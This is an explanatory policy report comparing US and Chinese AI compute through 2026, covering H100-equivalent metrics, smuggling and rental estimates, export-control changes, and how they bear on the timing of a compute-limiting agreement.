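# The US–China balance in AI compute to 2030 and the timing of an agreement to limit it

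## What is being compared when people speak of a compute balance?

The compute balance between the United States and China is a comparison of the computing power, or "compute", that each country can use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The United States has several times as much as China. Since October 2022, Washington has also used export controls to restrict what China can buy. These are government rules that forbid the sale of certain goods to certain buyers, or require a licence for it. China is building its own chip industry in response. The size of the gap matters for commerce and military planning. It also affects whether the two governments could agree to limit AI compute, and when they would have the best chance of doing so.

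### The chips

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. That arithmetic is mostly multiplication and addition on very large tables of numbers, and an accelerator does it quickly by performing thousands of operations at once. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips are all accelerators. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an explainer from the research institute Epoch AI, gives the 2022 release price of Nvidia's H100 as $34,000 and the power draw of a single AI chip at full load as about 1,000 watts, roughly that of a microwave oven. The largest AI projects need tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips.

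Two parts of the chip matter here, the logic die and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The logic die does the calculations. How fast it can do them depends partly on the process node, or manufacturing generation, because nodes with a smaller number of nanometres pack transistors more densely. HBM sits beside the logic die and consists of stacked memory dies, connected to it by thousands of fine wires. It stores the model's numbers and feeds them to the logic die, which sits idle if they arrive too slowly. A country can be short of one part but not the other. Epoch AI's 2026 study of whether Huawei can catch up with Nvidia found that memory currently limits Huawei's production.

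Developers need compute both to train models and to run them. During training, a developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through a model for weeks, repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights. More compute allows a larger model, or more experiments before the developer settles on a design. Running the finished model is called inference. Every answer uses compute, so a firm's chips limit how many customers it can serve and how many AI agents it can keep running. Inference has two stages, which use a chip differently. Processing the user's request, called prefill, takes a lot of arithmetic. Producing the reply, called decode, happens one small piece at a time, and the chip has to fetch the weights from memory repeatedly, so memory speed tends to limit how fast the reply is produced.

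### Adding unlike chips together

Counting chips overstates China's share of computing power. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, partly because it relies more on weaker chips (何 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, based on Epoch's customs data).

Analysts therefore convert everything into H100-equivalents, or H100e. They divide a chip's rated arithmetic speed by that of one Nvidia H100 and multiply the result by the number of chips:

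H100e = number of chips × (rated speed of the chip ÷ rated speed of an H100)

Huawei's flagship chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, is rated at 1 petaFLOP (a thousand trillion operations a second) in FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits. The H100 is rated at 1.979 petaFLOPs in the same format, so one Ascend 950 counts as about 0.505 H100 equivalents (H100e), and a data centre with 100,000 of them counts as about 50,500. *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI's database of accelerator shipments, uses the same calculation to put Google's TPUv7 at about 2.3 H100e. Epoch chose 8-bit arithmetic because the major AI labs now use it widely for both training and inference. The older Ascend 910C does not natively support FP8, so Epoch's Huawei study compares it with the H100 at 16-bit precision.

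The H100e is based on chip specifications but leaves out a good deal, including memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can pass between a chip's memory and its arithmetic units. Nvidia's H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory, as the think tank IFP points out. Its bandwidth is 4.8 terabytes a second against the H100's 3.35, according to the reference table in *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, an online textbook, yet each chip counts as one H100e. The omission matters more for the H20, which Nvidia designed to fit under the American limits on arithmetic speed and sold in China until April 2025. An H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e, but it has high bandwidth, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a chip-by-chip tally from a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that it may beat the H100 at inference. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as about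 224,000 H100e.

The version of Huawei's Ascend 950 meant for decode has half the arithmetic speed of an H100 but slightly more memory bandwidth, at 4 terabytes a second. A sister version with cheaper memory manages only 1.6 terabytes a second but has the same H100e score, because the score is based on arithmetic speed. H100e therefore tends to understate the Chinese stock for running models, as opposed to training them. The difference can be large. In Epoch's projection for 2028, Huawei's output using only Chinese memory is about 1% of Nvidia's by arithmetic and 3.2% by bandwidth.

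The newest chips have improved at inference faster than their arithmetic ratings suggest. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year when 8-bit compute grew only 2.6 times. Most new compute goes to the United States, so H100e may also understate the American lead in inference. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* describes a replacement measure that adds memory and the links between chips. ChinaTalk's estimate of the Chinese total uses H100e.

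A count in H100e also leaves out the links between chips. A large training run divides the work among thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. The H800, which Nvidia sold in China until the United States restricted it in October 2023, had roughly the arithmetic speed of an H100 but slower connections to other chips. It still counts as a full H100e, which overstates its value for training. For Huawei's chips, it is harder to tell whether the count is too high or too low. Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 chips, each of which can reach any other at full speed. Huawei's current system joins 384 chips on slower links, and its next one is to join 8,192, though at that size traffic between distant chips has to share routes that may become congested. Epoch thinks Huawei competes best in large systems, but Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well its biggest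 one performs.

Software shifts the comparison in the opposite direction from memory, and perhaps by more. A chip's rated speed is its maximum, and how close it gets depends on the software. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm whose measurements Epoch cites, found that the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens (fragments of words) per second per chip with one program for serving models and 9,228 with another. Leading AI companies have used Nvidia's software, CUDA, heavily for years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is far less mature, so H100e overstates what Ascend chips deliver in practice. This could change, since a shortage of foreign chips gives Chinese labs a strong reason to work on CANN.

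As long as the United States has several times China's total, these errors hardly affect the judgment of which country is ahead. They would matter a great deal if the totals were close, because one country could have a clear lead in training even if the two were tied in H100e.

### Stock and flow

A country's compute stock is the total computing power of the accelerators that owners based there hold on a given date. Its compute flow is the computing power added to that stock in a year through production, imports or smuggling. Export controls affect the flow but not the chips that have already arrived.

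In most industries that would make controls slow to bite, but the world's stock of accelerators is very young. It has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The flow has grown more slowly of late: Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions have risen about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If a stock grows 2.5 times in a year, then 60% of it at the end of that year is less than a year old. Suppose a country with a tenth of the world total added nothing while everyone else carried the total up at that rate. Its share would be 4% after one year and 1.6% after two. Growth this fast is also why Epoch's database can ignore the retirement of old chips without much error. (The database counts chips on delivery, so some of the "stock" is still waiting for a building or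 a power line.)

A country's share of the stock of compute can differ from its share of the flow. 何 reported that the United States accounted for 72% of the compute acquired worldwide since 2022, but 78% of the compute acquired in the first half of 2026.

### Owned, located, rented, usable

Even with an agreed unit and an agreed date, "China's compute" can mean four things.

A compute balance can compare how much compute Chinese and American firms own. China looks weakest on this measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025 to Chinese companies and over 70% to five American firms: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google alone held about a quarter. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and compute that Chinese firms rent abroad.

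The compute balance can refer to the compute located in each country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That is a US lead of about seven to one. The ownership figures imply a lead of at least fourteen to one, but the two counts use different data and dates. Location determines which country's laws and electricity grid a machine depends on, and where an inspector could visit it.

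Rented compute is the least visible part in official or corporate records. ChinaTalk estimates that the chips inside China and those that Chinese firms reach over the internet total 2.8 million H100e, more than an eighth of the world total. About 1 million of that (range 600,000 to 1.8 million) was rented abroad. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. The biggest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's rental estimate is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that links ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, with the American firm Oracle. If Oracle owns a chip there and ByteDance rents it, the chip is American by ownership, Malaysian by location and Chinese by use.

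Rented compute is also the easiest kind to lose. In April 2026 American rules generally allowed Chinese customers to use foreign data centres. Epoch AI noted this in its study of smuggling, which therefore counts only chips that physically entered China. In November the Commerce Department began requiring cloud providers to obtain licences, and Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four south-east Asian countries while it worked out how to comply, according to seldon.report's *26 November 2026* (2026), a digest of Financial Times reporting.

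The last quantity is the compute that a country's firms can use well with the software they have. Nobody publishes a figure for this, but it is clearly smaller than the nominal total. The Chinese lab DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. Smuggled chips may also be less usable, because Nvidia will not service them. ChinaTalk adds that distance makes rented chips unsuitable for large training runs. This is less convincing, because the heavy data traffic in training is between chips in the same building, and engineers in Beijing need only send instructions and collect results. A reader who replied to the article thought that China's rules on sending user data abroad were a more likely obstacle.

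### Who controls the supply

Making an accelerator takes four things: a design, a factory, memory and the tools that equip the factories. Most of the leading designers are American (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD), and Huawei is the largest in China. Nearly all of them use TSMC, whose plants are mostly in Taiwan, to make their chips. Huawei now relies mainly on SMIC, a Chinese firm that cannot get beyond a 5-nanometre-class process this decade without better tools. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), while China's CXMT is only beginning to produce it in volume. ASML of the Netherlands alone makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features, and American and Japanese companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron supply much of the other equipment. A chokepoint is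 a step that a few firms in the United States or allied countries control and that their governments can close to China. China will be self-sufficient when it can make useful quantities of AI chips without foreign chips, memory or tools. That requires much less than matching American output, since Huawei's output in 2026 is under 4% of Nvidia's alone.

### Two claims about timing

A compute agreement would be a mutual, verified limit on the amount of AI compute or on its uses. It might cap each country's total stock or the amount it adds each year, or forbid training runs above a certain size. The negotiators would have to decide which compute counts, and a cluster like the one in Johor would be hard to classify.

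One claim is that the two governments must agree on limits while China still depends on foreign suppliers. During that time, the United States and its allies can restrict much of what reaches China and estimate the totals, which gives Beijing a reason to bargain and makes cheating harder to hide. A self-sufficient China would need a deal less, and its chips would be harder to count.

The opposing claim is that an agreement becomes easier once the two countries are near parity, meaning that their compute stocks are close enough that neither expects a decisive advantage. A country far ahead has little desire to give up its lead, and a country far behind will not sign a limit that keeps it in second place.

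## How much AI compute does each country have now?

At the end of 2025, American companies owned at least 15 million H100e, out of a world total near 20 million. About 2 million were in China. The American figure is based on company accounts and is fairly reliable. The Chinese figure is much less certain, because smugglers brought in perhaps a third of the compute.

### What companies own

No government or company publishes a register of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates who owns them from sales. It divides each chip designer's revenue by an estimated average price to get the number of chips sold, then assigns those chips to owners. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Nvidia has disclosed that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from large cloud companies. Financial analysts have estimated that in 2024 about 21% of the revenue came from Microsoft, 11% from Meta and 8% each from Amazon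 and Google. Epoch checks these shares against the companies' capital spending. For 2025 it raised Meta's share to about 13%, because a constant 11% would have meant that Nvidia's chips were a shrinking part of Meta's budget in a year when Meta was spending heavily on AI. The chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves are easier to assign, because Epoch counts them all as belonging to their designer.

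For China, Epoch starts from Nvidia's revenue on the chips it designed for the Chinese market and adds 10–20% of the A100s Nvidia sold before the October 2022 controls. This comes to about 400,000 H100e of officially purchased Nvidia hardware. Epoch then adds AMD's sales to China and every Ascend chip Huawei has sold. Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as China's largest source of computing power, at least by rated speed.

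At the end of 2025, Chinese owners held just over 5% of the world's AI compute, or a little more than 1 million H100e. The five largest American owners held 71%, or about 14 million H100e, and Epoch AI calculated that their share had risen from 63% in early 2024. Two more American firms, the cloud company CoreWeave (about 850,000 H100e) and the AI developer xAI (about 550,000), bring the American share to roughly 78%. Smaller cloud companies and other countries' national AI projects own much of the rest.

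Epoch counts chips on delivery, so the American total includes some that are not yet running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chips are often delivered first to a firm that assembles servers. Installation can take weeks or months more. The stock has been growing so fast that a three-month delay would leave at least a fifth of it idle at any moment.

The Chinese total leaves out smuggled chips, rented compute, and chips from Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and other Chinese designers. Those designers are missing because Epoch AI tracks the sales of only five chip designers, and Huawei is the only Chinese one. Smuggling is the largest gap in the count of chips inside China.

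### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most detailed public estimate of how many restricted chips have reached China. Epoch first listed the alleged cases from 2024 and 2025 that it could find in American indictments and press investigations. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Most are small (one involves six chips), and two make up almost nine-tenths of the total.

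The largest case, at 141,000 H100e, involves servers from the American company Supermicro. The Justice Department alleges that several employees sold $2.5 billion of them to a front company, which was passing them on to China. The indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth arrived, though other passages suggest that prosecutors believe at least half did. The other large case, at 111,000 H100e, involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's own checks of its sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch lists the missing 50,000 as possibly diverted. In November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts what American firms can sell to it, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*.

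Epoch discounts the cases on this list because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers reached China, and that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips did. It subtracts about another fifth for inaccurate reporting, then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling.

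The total depends heavily on that last step, as a rough calculation shows. Taking the middle of the range for both big cases gives about 190,000 H100e, which the discount for inaccurate reporting reduces to about 150,000. Epoch's median assumption is that a quarter of diverted compute has been discovered, which gives a total of about 600,000. If only a tenth has been discovered, the total is 1.5 million; if four-fifths has, it is about 190,000. Epoch's full model, which repeatedly draws each uncertain number at random, gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

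The detection rate is based more on analogy than on measurement. Epoch drew it partly from research on tax evasion, where about 25% of cases are detected, and corporate fraud, where about 33% are. It argues that detection should be easier than for most contraband, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier shipments. Epoch reports the range inconsistently, as 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a footnote.

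Epoch also estimated smuggled compute from dealers' sales inside China. Selling restricted chips is legal there, so dealers advertise and reporters can count them. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times nearly 100 shops. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips from him at a time. Epoch multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, following an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It then raised the result because it assumed that dealers handle only about 82% of smuggled chips and that buyers arrange the rest themselves. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The range is wide largely because Epoch assumed that each dealer sells anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

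Epoch's final estimate is 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It blends the two estimates, with more weight on the one from indictments and press cases. The range is narrower than either of the originals, partly because Epoch averaged random draws from both, so a high draw from one often offsets a low draw from the other. This is reasonable if the two methods' errors are independent. But both could easily miss the same thing, such as a large company that quietly imports chips for its own use, and in that case the true range is wider.

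About three-quarters of the smuggling in Epoch's estimate took place in 2025. The restriction on the H20 that April gave Chinese buyers a new reason to buy smuggled chips, and the Financial Times reported that dealers sold over $1 billion of them in the following three months. ChinaTalk's estimate for the two years is 452,000 H100e, lower than Epoch's 660,000, mostly because Epoch assumes that smugglers moved more of Nvidia's newest and fastest chips. The gap is smaller in number of chips. Epoch estimates 466,000, while CNAS's figure for 2024 and ChinaTalk's for 2025 add up to about 378,000. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips, which does not conflict with Epoch's H100e estimate because it is a number of chips.

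Trade statistics offer a check on smuggling estimates that doesn't rely on prosecutors or reporters. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the $3.2 billion difference bought as much compute per dollar as the Supermicro servers, it would amount to about 180,000 H100e. Some of the difference may be legal trade that the two countries recorded differently. For example, China might list a server as Malaysian because it was assembled there, while Malaysia lists it as an export to Hong Kong. Adding the 180,000 to Epoch's cases could also count some chips twice, since Megaspeed's data centres are in Malaysia.

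More evidence about the Malaysian route appeared in November 2026. Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte used serial numbers to trace servers with banned Nvidia chips, reportedly found in Shanghai, to shipments it had made to a Malaysian customer a year earlier (The Star, *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer*, 2026).

C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual purchases in Chinese government records and trade data. The government records show that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts, bought through companies that lacked the proper credentials, and most of the buyers have ties to the government and the defence industry. The trade data show 50 shipments, worth about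 $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The purchases and shipments together come to less than 1% of the value in the Supermicro indictment. C4ADS counted only chips identified in the documents and considers the true volume almost certainly larger. Its findings are good evidence of who buys the chips and by what route, but give little indication of the total.

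A newer claim is higher than Epoch's median. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If this refers to the power the servers draw, it equals about 1 million H100e for a fleet of H100s, or about 1.3 million for newer chips, based on the power figures Epoch uses for American data centres. Both numbers fall within Epoch's range. The claim dates from December 2026, so it may include shipments after Epoch's cut-off.

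### China's total

Epoch puts the nearly 300,000 H100e in its list of cases at a quarter of what China had bought legally or made at home. The legal and domestic supply is therefore about 1.2 million H100e. Adding the median for smuggling gives a total of almost 1.9 million:

1,200,000 + 660,000 = 1,860,000 H100e

Smuggled chips make up 35% of China's total. Across Epoch's range, that total runs from 1.5 million, with a fifth of it smuggled, to 2.8 million, with more than half smuggled. The world total is 20 million in every case, because Epoch already counts the smuggled chips in Nvidia's sales.

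ChinaTalk similarly estimates that there are about 1.8 million H100e of hardware inside China, with 460,000 from legal imports, 452,000 from smuggling and 904,000 from Chinese manufacturers. This is limited support for Epoch's estimate, because ChinaTalk took its figures for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei from Epoch, and both smuggling estimates build on the CNAS study. ChinaTalk also counts about 200,000 H100e from nine smaller Chinese chipmakers that are missing from Epoch's ownership data, the largest being Alibaba's T-Head with 70,500. Adding their chips to Epoch's 1.86 million gives what is probably the best single estimate of the hardware in China at the end of 2025, just under 2.1 million H100e, or about a tenth of the world's stock.

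Epoch AI's newest count, released in October 2026, also puts China's share at a tenth. Almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, so Epoch used customs records to estimate where they went next. It then added China's domestic production. The count covers chips acquired since 2022, including the first half of 2026, so it is not a strict check on the figure for the end of 2025. But it suggests that the 5% from the ownership data understates how much compute is physically in China.

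ChinaTalk's headline figure of 2.8 million H100e, which includes rented compute, has a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. ChinaTalk also published an estimate by Nick Corvino, who calculated how much compute China would need to train and run its models and also got roughly 2.8 million. The two analysts compared results only after both had finished. Even so, the analyst who counted chips is confident only that the number is right to within a factor of ten. News of the Supermicro indictment alone raised his median estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 H100e to 312,000.

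By these totals, American companies owned roughly seven times as much compute as there was in China, and five to six times as much as Chinese companies could use, including rentals. The gap between the largest sites is wider. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, use satellite images and public documents to estimate that Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's biggest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

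The totals for the end of 2025 are nearly a year old, and the American total has grown very quickly since. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is about as much compute as there was inside China at the end of 2025.

### Why other figures differ

The claim that China has about 15% of the world's AI compute usually comes from an older Epoch dataset of individual clusters, which are large groups of chips that work together in one place. The dataset covers only 10–20% of world capacity. The website *US vs China* uses it to put the totals for March 2025 at 850,000 H100e in the United States and 110,000 in China. A Federal Reserve note (2026) that uses Epoch's data on clusters treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China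 discloses little. But China's true share could be higher or lower than 15%, because the dataset also misses most American capacity and nobody knows whether it misses a larger part of one country's capacity than of the other's.

China's government publishes a capacity figure too, in exaFLOPS (a million trillion operations a second). The official total for the middle of 2025 was 788 exaFLOPS. Chinese agencies normally quote this figure at 16-bit precision, at which an H100 performs about 0.99 petaFLOPs, or roughly a thousandth of an exaFLOP. The conversion is therefore

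788 ÷ 0.00099 ≈ 800,000 H100e

A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to an official speech that gives 1,590 exaFLOPS for the end of 2025, which converts to about 1.6 million H100e. Capacity could have doubled in six months, or officials may have changed what they count.

The official total measures something different from the estimates above, so any close match would probably be luck. It covers installed capacity, some of which is underused. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) reports that this is true of part of the country's low- and mid-tier capacity, because of incompatible software and poor matching of supply to demand, even while advanced chips are scarce. But the total may leave out smuggled chips, since companies have an obvious reason not to report them.

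### The estimates side by side

| Source and date of the figure | China | United States | What it covers | Likely bias for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ownership, end of 2025 | Just over 5%, about 1 million H100e | 71% for five companies, about 14 million H100e | Chips bought legally, plus Huawei's | Too low: omits smuggling, rentals and smaller Chinese chipmakers |
| Epoch AI, smuggling added to legal and domestic supply, end of 2025 | About 1.9 million H100e (1.5–2.8 million) | No figure | Chips inside China | Slightly low without smaller chipmakers; smuggled part very uncertain |
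| ChinaTalk, chips in China, published April 2026 | About 1.8 million H100e | No figure | Legal, smuggled and domestic chips | May be low on smuggling; shares much of Epoch's data |
| ChinaTalk, all access, published April 2026 | 2.8 million H100e (1.8–4.8 million) | No figure | The same chips plus compute rented abroad | Could be far off either way, mainly because of rentals |
| Epoch AI, customs records, 2022 to mid-2026 | About 10% | 72% | Chips by location, including China's own | Unclear: goods can move on after customs records them |
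| *US vs China*, from Epoch's cluster data, March 2025 | 110,000 H100e | 850,000 H100e | Known large clusters, 10–20% of world capacity | Far too low as a total; unreliable as a share |
| Chinese government, mid-2025 | 788 exaFLOPS, about 0.8 million H100e | No figure | Installed capacity that officials report | High for compute in use; probably low on smuggled chips |

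## How much foreign compute can China still buy or rent?

In November 2026, both of China's legal routes to foreign compute narrowed within a few days. Nvidia stopped shipping the best chip it was licensed to sell in China, though Beijing had already been blocking most of these chips. Washington began requiring licences for large overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. The licence requirement matters more because Chinese companies rent far more foreign compute than they have recently managed to buy.

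### From the H800 to the H200

Since October 2022 the US government has set technical limits on the chips China can buy, and Nvidia has designed chips to fit under them. The first limits applied to chips that combined high arithmetic speed with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and sold the H800. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, extended the limits to chips like the H800. Nvidia then cut the arithmetic speed instead to make the H20.

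In April 2025 the American government began requiring a licence for the H20 as well, then changed its mind that summer. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that America should sell China enough chips to get its developers addicted to American technology. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

The H200 was a much larger concession, with more than six times the H20's arithmetic speed. Donald Trump said in December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, that he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers. The next month the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with a case-by-case review. The new policy covers chips with less than 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth and a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's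 speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 or H200 therefore scores

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The Bureau of Industry and Security named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that qualify, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but chips bound for China go through the United States first, where the government collects a 25% tariff.

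### Where the licensed chips went

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, according to licensing data that a congressional committee released in November (Reuters, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, AsiaOne, 2026). Companies had asked for 3.4 million chips, which together would provide more than one and a half times all the compute in China at the end of 2025.

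About ten Chinese companies had permission to buy the H200. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military, accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, complained to Reuters that over 30% of the chips "sent to China" had gone to such companies. That share is correct for approved chips, but sellers had sent very few of them by then. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000.

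Beijing was the main obstacle to Chinese companies buying Nvidia's H200s. The Information, a technology publication, reported in July that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited numbers for training. The total might be under 200,000, and officials wanted the companies to favour Chinese chips for inference. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of the chips Washington had licensed would have to stay outside the mainland. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

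Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by early November (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Installed in working servers, the chips would draw about 0.9 gigawatts, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor.

The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That is $4,000 per chip for 600,000 chips, but an H200 probably costs closer to $30,000. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, which would roughly match Reuters' report that several large internet companies had received 10,000 each. American export rules also treat Hong Kong as part of China, so Kessler's "minimal" exports in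 July should have included any chips already stored there. Either Nvidia has not yet booked most of the stockpile as sales to China, or Reuters' sources overstated it.

If they were right, the stockpile amounts to 600,000 H100e, more than all the Nvidia hardware that Epoch AI thinks China had officially bought by the end of 2025. Letting it into China would have raised the total AI compute there at that date by nearly 30%.

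The stockpile is also close to a year of production by Huawei, China's largest chip designer. If the world adds 30–35 million H100e this year and Nvidia makes about 60% of that, Huawei, at under 4% of Nvidia's output, makes at most 700,000 to 850,000 H100e. Huawei would need almost 1.2 million Ascend 950s to match the stockpile's arithmetic speed, or 720,000 of the version with faster memory to match its bandwidth. One decision by Chinese officials would therefore add as much compute as Huawei produces in most of a year. The United States would still be ahead, but its lead, based on the totals for the end of 2025, would fall from about seven to one to between five and six to one.

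On 17 November, the week after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, his interim successor Colette Kress announced that the company was no longer shipping licensed H200s to China. She had also left them out of Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, but Nvidia may have stopped because it had a warehouse full of chips that customers could not collect.

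Chinese companies have tried to make up the difference with a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export limits. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, at a list price of over $35 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). They will not receive most of these cards. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, reported that Nvidia might fill 5–10% of the orders. A later Tom's Hardware report, *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, put the share at 1% and attributed this to short supply. One per cent of $70 billion would buy about 60,000 cards.

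### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that rents chips abroad can avoid both governments' import and export limits because the chips never enter China. Renting was legal because the US government's definition of an export did not cover it. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside its rules, and took the same position in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

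The January rule kept the presumption of refusal for chip sales to Chinese companies' operations in third countries. In guidance dated 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters they still needed a licence for such sales. So a ByteDance subsidiary in Malaysia could rent an H200 from another company but had little chance of buying one.

Cloud companies do not publish lists of their customers, so every estimate of rented compute is indirect. ChinaTalk's central figure is 1 million H100e.

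Subtraction gives a lower figure. Nick Corvino estimates that China needs about 2.8 million H100e, and subtracting the 2.1 million inside China leaves 700,000 to be rented. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's compute, which implies a little over 600,000 rented H100e once the smuggled chips are removed. But any error in the smuggling estimate produces an error of about the same size in these figures. Under Corvino's total, China would have nothing left to rent if smugglers had brought in 1.6 million H100e, the top of Epoch's range, and about 1.1 million if they had brought in 290,000, the bottom. A figure between 600,000 and 1 million fits all three central estimates, and the evidence probably can't narrow it much further.

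### The November rule

Most of that compute now needs a licence. The new rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an export rule.

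Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert to its clients, sets out the terms. The rule took effect on 19 November. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to certain customers. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. In H100s the threshold is

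12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

This is far smaller than a modern training cluster. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a cluster across several buildings, because data centres that share work over a network count as one. Chinese companies could still rent smaller amounts at many unconnected sites, which might work for inference. But they would need more than 1,300 such sites to replace 1 million H100e, and none of the sites could host a large training run.

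Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". An operator may therefore worry more about whether it can buy the next generation of chips than about its current contract. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments could be challenged.

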